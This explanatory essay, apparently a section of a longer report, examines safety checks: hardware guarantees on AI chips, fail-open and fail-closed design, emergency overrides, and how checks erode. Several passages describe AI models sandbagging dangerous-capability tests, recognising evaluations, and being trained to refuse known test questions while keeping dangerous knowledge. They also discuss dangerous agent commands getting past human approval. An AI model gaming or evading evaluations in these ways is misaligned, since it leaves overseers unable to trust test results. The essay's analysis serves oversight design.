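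The counter also can't distinguish a dangerous calculation from a harmless one. *Resourced Authority* (2026) leaves that judgement to people outside the chip and locates the real power in the key that signs the licences. An official who holds that key alone can license an unevaluated training run or shut down a safe one.

### Guarantee processors

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would allow more detailed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which is an attempt at complete mediation in hardware.

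The processor can sign statements about what the AI chip has done. Processors in many machines can combine their records to show, for example, that a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing the model. They can also enforce rules. For instance, they could require training to stop if the model scores too high on a dangerous-capability test. They could also let the weights leave an enclosure only in encrypted form, and let only approved enclosures with the right safeguards decrypt them.

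To keep the rules and security up to date, the processor could require new software about every three months and block the AI chip if the update didn't arrive. If someone broke into the enclosure, a separate mechanism would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might train a model to do badly on the test, and that preventing this is a very hard open problem. The processor also can't detect what people will do with the results. A search for flaws in a bank's software looks the same whether the user means to repair them or rob the bank.

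No one has built a complete flexHEG system for large-scale AI. Ansari classes both flexHEGs and chip off-switches as needing research and development, and he classes approval of training runs by several parties with separate keys as speculative. He cites an estimate that chips able to count and limit their own calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. If development started at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that until then, a large share of the world's computing power would lie outside any such scheme, because older chips would keep working.

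### Tampering

The owner of a licensed chip keeps it in their own building, possibly for years, and may have a government's resources to attack it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, so that disabling a few would not unlock the rest of the chip. Ansari reports that 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, so space isn't the main difficulty.

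An attacker could also interfere at the factory. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that inspectors thoroughly test one in every thousand finished devices. If 1,000 devices in a large production run were bad, the inspectors would have about a 63% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one were bad, the chance would be 0.1%. Sampling therefore protects much better against secret training than against theft, because training a large model in secret would take many bad devices, while Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a finished model might take only one.

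Rival governments might also suspect each other of building a secret bypass into the check. To address this, the device could have two guarantee processors, one made by each side, and shut down if their outputs differ. The rivals would still have to agree on the enclosure and the part that compares the outputs.

### Detecting a violation or preventing it

People often discuss these mechanisms together, but some only reveal that somebody has broken a rule.

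| Mechanism | What happens when someone breaks the rule | Does it need a later penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Browser check for logged certificates | The browser blocks the page | No |
| Chip licence | The chip stops or slows down | No, unless someone tampers with it |
| Public certificate log | The website's owner can find the false certificate | Yes |
| Chip location check | The seller or government learns that a chip may have moved | Yes |
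| Whistleblower programme | Officials hear about it from an employee | Yes |

Location checks are closest to becoming law. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which returns a signed reply. A signal can't cover more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within ten milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network may have caused the delay. The checks are meant to catch smugglers, who move up to 10,000 chips at a time, according to a researcher in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

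The US Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Huizenga's (2026) version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, accepts physical audits as well as electronic checks. It also states that it does not direct the government to require a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. As of early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill in the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed it (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Nvidia had also announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its location-tracking software.

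A bill aimed only at detecting smuggling was evidently easier to agree on. *The Chip Security Act*, in which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports the bill, quotes Nvidia's stated position: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that even the tracking mechanism the bill requires could give attackers a new way in. The bill wouldn't make a chip refuse to run an unevaluated model, and it doesn't apply to chips in the United States, where many leading developers train their models.

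### Six ways to verify an international agreement

If governments agreed to evaluate powerful models before release, each would want to know whether the others were doing so. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that checking this would require inspectors to confirm both that declared data centres are doing what their owners say and that nobody has an undeclared one. The study covers only computing work that uses thousands of AI chips for months.

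Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, which either intercept the data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence without the others.

If each layer has a 50% chance of catching a violation and the layers are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%. But a government that frightens its engineers into silence may defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and good counter-intelligence could defeat the spies too. If those three layers always succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 94%. The 50% is an assumption, and it may be too high for the technical layers, which Baker and colleagues expect people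 to be able to get around until researchers solve a long list of problems. The layers that rely on people are available sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. These conclusions come from a working paper that drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews and had not yet been peer reviewed.

All six layers only detect violations, so a government willing to be caught can go ahead. In a model by Petrie and colleagues, detection is enough to sustain an agreement if it is fast enough to keep a cheat's chance of winning the race at 75% or less, an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If losing is worth nothing, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 1.01, against 1 for keeping the agreement. A government that expected a bigger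 prize, or doubted the danger, would cheat even if it was certain to be caught.

Rules enforced by the chips themselves would stop such a government from using those chips. If it had the factories, it could still leave the agreement by making chips without guarantee processors, but that would take longer than breaking a promise.

### Relocation, power and public weights

Developers may move to whichever supplier checks them least. This has already happened with export controls. When Chinese companies could no longer buy the most advanced US chips, many apparently rented them in neighbouring countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. The November rule was a response to this renting, and came about three years after the restriction on sales. Jones Day's *United States Imposes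 License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that existing providers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

Relocation is harder further up the supply chain. There are many data centres, but one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. A refusal by TSMC would be very hard to avoid, which also makes it dangerous. Whoever controlled the licences could cut off a rival's companies during a trade dispute, or a hostile country's hospitals during a war. Ansari thinks many governments would find that unacceptable.

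Petrie and colleagues would require several major states to approve any rule, so that no single state could use the rules for its own ends. They also note that devices limited to verification would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. This advantage of detection may justify accepting weaker enforcement. Private companies need limits too. A cloud provider that sells its own AI models shouldn't be able to reject a competitor's attestation without giving a reason that an outsider can review.

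These refusals do little to control models whose weights are already public. A person who runs one on their own computer doesn't need a cloud provider, an app store or a licence. Cloud providers could refuse to run such a model on thousands of machines, but they might not recognise it after fine-tuning, which changes its fingerprint. A website that hosts model files could demand an attestation before accepting an upload. That would stop an honest developer from publishing an unevaluated model by mistake, but a determined one could still use a file-sharing network.

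## Deciding what happens when the check breaks or an emergency arises

If a developer's machines, cloud provider and customers all refuse a model without proof that it was evaluated, a fault in the system that verifies the proof could stop the model everywhere at once. The designer has to decide in advance whether a broken check should let actions through (fail open) or block them (fail closed). A fire exit that unlocks when the power goes off fails open, and a bank vault that stays locked fails closed.

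### When to block

While the check is out of order, nobody can tell good actions from harmful ones, so the designer has to treat them all alike. Blocking is better when

p × H > C

where p is the chance that an action is harmful, H is the harm it would do, and C is the cost of blocking a good action. Suppose a payment company's fraud check breaks down. A fraudulent payment costs $500,000, and holding up a good one costs $2. The two sides are equal when p is 2 ÷ 500,000, or one harmful payment in 250,000. The table shows what happens if customers send a million payments during the outage.

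| Harmful payments | Cost of letting everything through | Cost of blocking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $500,000 | $2 million |
| 1 in 250,000 | $2 million | $2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $2 million |

p has to be the rate of fraudulent payments during an outage, and ordinary records don't give that rate if an adversary can cause the outage. Suppose the company's records show one fraudulent payment in a million, which seems to favor fail-open. If the company chooses fail-open because it has planned only for accidental outages, a thief who learns how to crash the check will crash it and then send 100 fraudulent payments. The rate rises to about one in 10,000, and the company loses $50 million.

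Failing closed instead helps an extortionist, who can shut the company down by crashing the check, which costs the company $2 million each time. Failing closed is probably still the better choice for a payment company, because delayed payments can go through later and stolen money may never be recovered. But in a hospital, a drug cabinet that stays locked when its check fails could kill someone.

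A designer can avoid some of this choice by making the check depend on fewer things. In the invented case of the AI developer, a serving machine can verify an attestation on its own and needs a connection only to check whether the evaluators have withdrawn it. If the connection fails, the machines could keep serving already verified models for up to a day and refuse any others. They might miss a withdrawal during that time, but a short outage wouldn't interrupt service to customers or let in a model that had never passed.

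### Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, Gmail, Google Drive and dozens of Google's cloud services began rejecting requests because a checking system, Service Control, had crashed. Service Control checks whether each outside request is authorised and whether the customer is within its quota (the amount of a service it may use). Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report.

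Two weeks earlier, Google had added code for new quota checks. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when it processed a certain kind of policy, and none appeared during the release. On 12 June, an automatic update added a policy with blank fields. The policy spread around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. Google had staged the release of the code but not the data, as CrowdStrike had with its faulty update.

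Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The new code had an off switch, which they finished applying about 40 minutes after the crash. In an early statement preserved in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), Google said it had recovered by bypassing the quota check. Most regions were working again within two hours. One large region took longer because all the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded its database.

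Google promised to separate the functions of Service Control and make them fail open, so that requests could continue if one check failed. This is clearly right for quotas. A customer who exceeds a quota for an hour uses some extra computing, whereas blocking everyone interrupted businesses around the world, so H is small and C is large in the formula. Failing open would also have done immediately what engineers took 40 minutes to do by hand.

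Failing open would be dangerous for authorisation, because a crash would let strangers read customers' files. Google did not specify which checks would fail open, but separating them at least lets it choose differently for each.

A system that has failed open may not be safe to leave that way, either. Pingoru also preserves Google's account of an outage on 18 July 2025, when part of its network lost contact with the equipment that controls it. The network failed open as planned, which caused no trouble at first and gave engineers a little time to make a repair. But eleven minutes after they identified the fault, a change in the network's layout sent traffic along poor routes, and customers began losing data in transit.

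Google's AI models had a similar failure on 27 February 2026, when a settings change disrupted the safety filter that serves all Gemini models and customers saw more errors for almost two hours (Google Cloud, 2026). The filter had in effect failed closed, though Google attributed the errors to overload and did not describe them as a deliberate precaution. This time Google promised better validation and alerts, and did not propose letting requests through unfiltered. That difference seems reasonable. Most unfiltered requests would be harmless, but if an outage let them through, people who wanted dangerous answers would have a reason to cause one.

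### A hard stop on a dangerous prescription

A check can also work properly and still give the wrong answer in a particular case. This is the main argument for soft stops, and some of the best evidence on it comes from hospitals.

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed dangerously. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a stronger control on this combination. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls it a "nearly hard stop". The computer blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

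The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the new control or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. The new control produced 194 alerts, and clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 111 of them (57.2%). Under the usual practice, clinicians did not reorder within ten minutes after 20 of 148 alerts (13.5%).

The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because the new control had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four came to harm. The board had at first refused to allow the trial because the benefit seemed so obvious that it would be unethical to have a comparison group.

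If clinicians facing the new control had responded like those without it, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have had the desired result. The control therefore prevented about 85 quick reorders but caused four delays. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled, which can't be determined from a count of orders. The formula for a broken check applies here too, since the ethics board was in effect weighing p × H against C without knowing p.

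*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* is a systematic review of 69 studies. Almost all found that alerts improved prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' health also found a benefit. The review mentions the delays in Strom's trial and a rise in the number of patients with infections after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten antibiotic courses in heart surgery. Because it includes all kinds of prescribing alerts, the review supports interrupting clinicians but doesn't establish that hard stops work better than soft ones. Strom's trial is more direct evidence on that point, though it tested only one pair of drugs.

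A hospital can also let clinicians continue with an order after they consult a pharmacist or specialist. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* counts this as a hard stop. When the trial's results came out, the Pennsylvania hospitals were using a pharmacist's call for this drug combination, and about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, some of them for good reasons. Pharmacists had also intervened in the trial's comparison group, where few clinicians changed their orders. A second person may prevent harmful delays, but won't stop many bad orders unless that person is willing to refuse them.

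### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units instead of the box for value, which created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in UK financial markets, describes what followed.

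The trader looked at a field that normally showed the basket's value. The price feed was down, so the program had used a price of −1, and the field read −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader. A warning about the total value had also lost its data and appeared without a figure, but neither failure stopped the order.

| Stage | Result | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | 349 orders | $444 billion |
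| Hard stops on orders over $2 billion or 200 million shares | 58 orders cancelled | $196 billion |
| Soft warnings | Trader dismisses them all at once | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation, showing the total | Trader clicks "OK" | $196 billion |
| Trading system rejects orders with missing data or closed markets | 7 orders rejected | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | 242 orders suspended | $24.6 billion |

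The hard and soft warnings appeared together in one box, which listed 711 messages and showed 18 at a time. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard stops. The trader could dismiss the 646 soft warnings without scrolling down to see them.

The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the remaining orders after about 14 minutes. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. The sales would have been far larger if the trading program had not been spreading the orders over the whole day. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of large financial firms, fined it £33.9 million.

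The hard stops removed more than half of the basket's value before trading, and the soft warnings removed nothing. A hard stop on the total would have cancelled the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and eleven days after the mistake the London firm added one at $4 billion. That limit is almost 70 times the sale the trader intended, so it would rarely block a genuine order of that kind.

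This suggests using both a soft warning and a hard stop on the same quantity. Citigroup's London office already had a soft warning for baskets above $100 million, a size that might be unusual but legitimate. A hard stop belongs where a legitimate order is very unlikely, as with the automatic credit limits that the Market Access Rule requires of US brokers. A hard limit can still be too high to help. Citigroup cut its $2 billion limit for a single stock to $250 million within days.

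### Designing an emergency override

Even a well-chosen hard stop will sometimes block something urgent. If staff have no official way round it, they will probably make an unofficial one, such as a shared password, and nobody will record its use. An emergency override is safer, but it still lets staff bypass the check, so the check is only as strong as the conditions for using the override.

Before any emergency, the organisation should name the people who may use the override, and it should keep enough of them on duty. Someone who would profit from the action may ask for an override but shouldn't approve it. A second person, with a different manager, should confirm that the emergency is real. Confirmation takes a few minutes if that person is on duty, but it could take all night if nobody has arranged cover.

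Permission to bypass or loosen a check should cover one exact action and end automatically. In March 2020, when the pandemic made share prices volatile, Citigroup loosened a control that suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far, raising the limit from 5% to 15%. That may well have been sensible that month, but nobody reviewed the new limit for more than two years, and the FCA found that the old one would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. If the change had had an expiry date, somebody would have had to ask for the looser limit again and explain why.

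The system should also notify someone outside the chain of command whenever people use the override. If the person using it has to send the notice, they may not send it. The recipient needs to be on duty and able to stop the action, because a message alone does little. During Citigroup's trading mistake, one monitoring team e-mailed a second team 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

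An override must not depend on the thing that has broken. In October 2026 a power cut hit a Google data centre in the UK. The backup generators didn't start because their controller wrongly registered that mains power was still available. Google Cloud reported that staff tried to switch to another supply through the same controller, which blocked the switch because of the same false reading. The batteries ran out before staff could restore power from the standby supply. Google has since added manual steps to the emergency procedure and has staff practise it twice a shift. Outage notices also need to be independent of the system that has failed. The June 2025 outage took down the site where Google reports outages, so its first public report came about an hour late.

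After an override, someone who wasn't involved should review what happened, and the normal check should still take place. If an override cancels the check instead of postponing it, people who use it avoid the work as well as the wait, and will want to use it again.

### When the override becomes the normal route

Suppose the developer makes 40 changes a year that each need a new attestation. An override takes two hours instead of the usual ten days. An outside evaluator keeps a separate count of real emergencies.

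| Year | Real emergencies | Overrides | Share of changes using the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5% |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 15% |
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 45% |

Emergencies haven't become more common, so at least 16 of the 18 overrides in the third year were not for emergencies. This can happen without anyone deciding to abandon the evaluation. A team uses the override for a doubtful case and nothing goes wrong. Other teams notice that the team finished first, and managers start setting launch dates that teams can meet only by using the override. By the third year, a team that waits ten days looks slow, and almost half the changes reach customers before anyone has evaluated them.

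Without the separate count, the developer could explain the increase as a run of bad luck. The count has to come from someone who doesn't benefit from calling events emergencies.

The results of the postponed evaluations help explain the increase. If nearly all the changes pass, the evaluation may be too slow or strict for changes of that kind, and the developer should improve it. If several fail, people may be using the override to avoid results they expect to be bad. Hospitals face a similar question about the alerts that clinicians dismiss. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, notes that clinicians have been dismissing a growing share of alerts and examines how often they were right to do so. It mentions possible remedies, including turning off alerts of little value and making some hard alerts soft.

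A ceiling on overrides forces this examination to happen early. If the developer has two real emergencies a year on average, and they occur independently, the chance of more than four in a year is only about 5%, so the developer could set the ceiling at four a year. A fifth override should still be possible, since a real emergency might come late in the year, but it should need approval from people further from the product, such as three of the five key holders.

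A year with no overrides may mean that there were no emergencies, or that staff found an easier way around the check. A practice override with a harmless change will at least show whether the official procedure works.

### An urgent fix to a model in service

The invented developer's model has a tool for running code. One Saturday, an engineer discovers that attackers are using a flaw in the tool to read other customers' files. The developer's rules require a new attestation for the repaired version, which takes ten days of testing.

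The developer should first switch the tool off. The evaluators have already agreed that removing a tool needs no new tests, so this doesn't require an override and ends the attack within minutes. But many customers rely on the tool. If each day without it costs $1 million, waiting ten days for the evaluation would cost $10 million.

Suppose also that a quickly tested repair has a 1% chance of introducing a defect that costs the developer $200 million. The developer's expected loss is $2 million, so the override looks worthwhile. If the defect could also do $5 billion of damage to outsiders, the total expected harm is more than $50 million and the tool should stay off.

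If the repair is safe enough to justify it, the override could work like this:

1. The security engineer on duty requests it, with evidence of the flaw and the fingerprint of the repaired system.
2. An evaluator on duty, who doesn't report to the product team, reproduces the flaw. An intruder might have invented the emergency, just as a thief might crash a fail-open check.
3. The evaluator runs two hours of tests aimed at what the repair could affect, and both people sign an emergency attestation.
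4. The serving machines accept it only if the model's weights and adapters match those in a valid full attestation.
5. The machines notify the outside evaluator and the government testing institute, either of which can stop the repaired version.
6. The emergency attestation expires after three days. Three of the five key holders can renew it until the ten-day evaluation is finished. If they don't, the machines go back to the approved version with the tool off.
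7. Within two weeks, someone who took no part reports to the board on whether the override was necessary.

Because of the fourth step, the product manager can't launch a new model by calling it a security fix. The machines enforce this limit automatically, so it doesn't depend on two tired people judging well.

It also rules out some genuine repairs. If the flaw is in the model's behaviour, the developer may have to retrain the model, which changes the weights. The emergency attestation won't work in that case, so the developer will have to block the affected uses, go back to an older approved model or stop the service until the full evaluation is complete. At $3 million a day that could cost $30 million, but retraining can change a model in ways that two hours of tests would miss.

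## Keeping the check affordable and meaningful

In the invented case, the product manager can no longer skip the ten-day evaluation, waive it on her own or pass off her launch as an emergency. But the evaluation still costs $30 million in lost time, so she has a reason to press the company to abolish it or replace it with a test that any model would pass.

US drivers got rid of a check like this in 1974. New cars of that model year would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts. Many owners disconnected the device, and so many complained that before the year was over Congress barred the government from requiring it.

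### Guards that workers defeat

Many industrial machines have a guard with an interlock, which stops the blade or press when somebody opens the guard. Between 2020 and 2022 DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers, surveyed 839 people, mostly workplace safety specialists, about how often workers get round these safeguards. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that, on average, they estimated that workers did so on 27.2% of machines. This includes 17.2% where workers defeated a safeguard for a particular task and then restored it, and 10% where they left it defeated, which also endangers colleagues who don't know. Defeating an interlock doesn't take much skill. The final draft of ISO's standard on interlocks (ISO, 2024) lists coins, adhesive tape and spare keys among the things people use.

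When asked which tasks led people to bypass safeguards, 63.3% of respondents named finding and clearing faults, 52.1% setting up the machine and 51.1% repairs. A worker doing these jobs often has to watch the machine move. If it runs only with the guard shut, she may not be able to see the fault, so she tapes down the guard's switch. DGUV has also warned that people don't always undo a change made for a rare job, so it can become permanent.

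The type of safeguard also affects how often workers defeat it. About 45% of respondents said that workers defeated movable guards frequently or permanently, but only 15% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when somebody reaches through a beam. DGUV says people find these devices less of a hindrance. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and were twice as likely to report an accident.

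These are estimates by people who chose to answer a survey on the subject, and nobody inspected the machines. The newer figure is lower than the roughly 37% from an investigation published in 2006, but this isn't clear evidence of progress, because the earlier study concentrated on metalworking and the newer survey's figure for wood and metal companies was 39.6%. The survey didn't compare interlocks with warnings that workers can ignore, so it can't show that hard stops cause more tampering. It does suggest that a hard stop lasts longer when people can do their jobs with it in place.

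The interlock standard, ISO 14119, has a section on reducing the motive to defeat the device. Fortress Safety, a company that sells interlocks, summarizes the previous edition's procedure in *ISO 14119 (2013)*. The designer asks whether anybody would want to defeat the interlock. If so, she tries to remove the motive, for example by adding a special mode for finding faults. She adds obstacles, such as switches that are harder to fool, only if a motive remains. The special mode has to be well designed. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) reports that workers defeated guards even on machines with safe modes, usually because the design blocked their view or slowed them down.

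### Taking days out of the evaluation

The hypothetical developer could also start with the motive for skipping the evaluation. Skipping it has an expected cost of $9 million and each day of waiting costs $3 million, so the developer would save money by running the evaluation if it took less than three days.

Suppose the ten days consist of two days of preparation, three of automated tests, three of expert testing and two of report writing. The developer could shorten this schedule as follows.

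| Change | Days remaining |
|---|---|
| Prepare while the model is still training | 8 |
| Run the automated and expert tests at the same time | 5 |
| Write up results as they arrive, leaving one day at the end | 4 |
| Use twice as many machines and experts | 2.5 |

The delay now costs $7.5 million. Even if the extra machines and experts cost another $1 million, testing is cheaper than skipping, and the developer still runs every test. Some tests can't be shortened this way, such as one that observes what a model does over a week of continuous work.

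The developer can also save time by reserving the full evaluation for riskier changes and reusing results for parts that haven't changed. But *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that, in AI agents, parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, a tool that reads private files and a tool that sends e-mail may each pass, but an agent with both can leak the files. The evaluators therefore have to test new combinations even when none of the parts has changed.

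Automation could reduce the cost much further. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a legal analysis, predicts that AI systems will be able to search other models for weaknesses, run evaluations and file the reports that regulators require. The prediction excludes physical work, tasks that need a person's input, and fixed waiting periods, which software cannot shorten.

The same analysis proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a new AI regulation takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. This would help small companies, which find compliance hardest to afford. But developers would face no requirement while the check stayed expensive, and tests for the most dangerous abilities may be among the last to become cheap. Somebody would have to decide when the tools were good enough, and the companies best placed to build them would gain if the regulation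 took effect later.

### When output doubles and review doesn't

People who have time to do a check today may not have time if they have more to check. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of code changes each engineer completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 developers there. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

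The company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many changes, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

| Share of changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. So the company had lost human review of about a fifth of its changes, and its review of many others was less thorough. This could happen without anyone arguing against code review, because the target counted changes and reviewing someone else's work didn't add to the count.

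It is less clear that this did any harm. Engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects. The AI reviewers may also have caught much of what people used to catch, and a reviewer can read a change carefully without commenting. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its output probably increased more than it would at most firms.

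He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for review as well as output, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. A stricter policy would limit how many changes one reviewer may approve in a day. Work awaiting review would then pile up, which is unpleasant, but managers would notice the shortage of reviewers and could hire more.

### Passing the test without being safe

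A company that can't remove a check can sometimes make it meaningless. Volkswagen could not sell a diesel car in the United States until the model had passed an emissions test, so it installed software that recognised the test. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected these conditions and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring emissions from cars as they drove them around California.

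An AI model can recognise a test without being programmed to. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during evaluations that it seemed to be in a test. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the model would behave worse.

Developers can also train a model on the test itself. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. People post these questions online, so they can end up in the training data by accident. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested for this by writing more than 1,000 new problems similar in difficulty to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models did about as well as on the originals.

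The developer wants a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, and could get one by training the model to refuse the known questions or answer them badly, without removing the dangerous knowledge. A user who phrased the request differently might still get an answer.

### Checkers paid by the people they check

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo and her colleagues had independent teams repeat some of the measurements. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles from their chimneys, but the independent teams found that 59% did.

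The researchers then ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories and published it in 2013. For about half the factories, they assigned an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. But it is unusually good evidence that the whole arrangement works, and that a required audit can be close to worthless without it.

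### Approving without reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone proves little, since most commands are harmless and even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is more informative because it shows that they read some of what they are asked to approve.

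Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to use the agent, and in each session replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was justifying its decision to make the filter the default, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own files were at stake. Even so, a check that stops so few dangerous commands needs replacing, since real users would have to be several times more alert than the testers to make it a good one.

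Some users have removed the check. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, it was unclear from the request what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

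Turning off approval requests isn't always careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them presumably watch the work as a whole instead of reading every command.

The easiest improvement is to ask less often. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, reading them all takes an hour and forty minutes. If it asks only about the ten irreversible actions, reading takes five minutes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly suggests showing users whether an action is reversible and requiring stronger confirmation when it isn't.

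### What no filter can do

Anthropic's filter missed 11% of the planted commands. A better filter would miss fewer, but no algorithm can block every possible dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones.

To see why, suppose somebody had such a filter. For any harmless program P, they could write a second program that runs P and then, if P finishes, deletes all the company's files. The second program is dangerous only if P finishes, so the filter would show whether any harmless P finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for programs in general, and restricting the question to harmless ones doesn't help, because a program can do its calculations without touching anything else. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

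Franco and Gershenson extend this argument to AI agents that can write and run code. They show that no general method can predict whether an agent will run a dangerous program, filter out all such programs, or certify that an agent will never create one. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can find the answer in principle, but the problem is then PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems.

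Their title claims that agent safety cannot be verified, but the proof only rules out a method that is right about every program. Someone could still prove that a particular program is safe, and the proof doesn't show how often a good filter will be wrong. Turing's result is also consistent with refusing every program that the designer can't show to be safe, which blocks all the dangerous programs along with some harmless ones.

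A practical check enforces narrow conditions that a machine can always decide, such as whether a payment is below $10,000 or whether a model's fingerprint matches its attestation. A designer worried about leaks can run a program on a machine with no network connection instead of trying to predict whether it will send data out.

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) tried simple rules of this kind on an AI agent that answered questions. Eight of the nine corrections came from fixed rules that cost nothing to run, and one came from an AI judge, but the trial had only 47 runs with one small model. A fixed rule also passes any error it doesn't describe, as Afoud and Wu point out, so a $10,000 limit will let an agent pay $9,000 to a thief.

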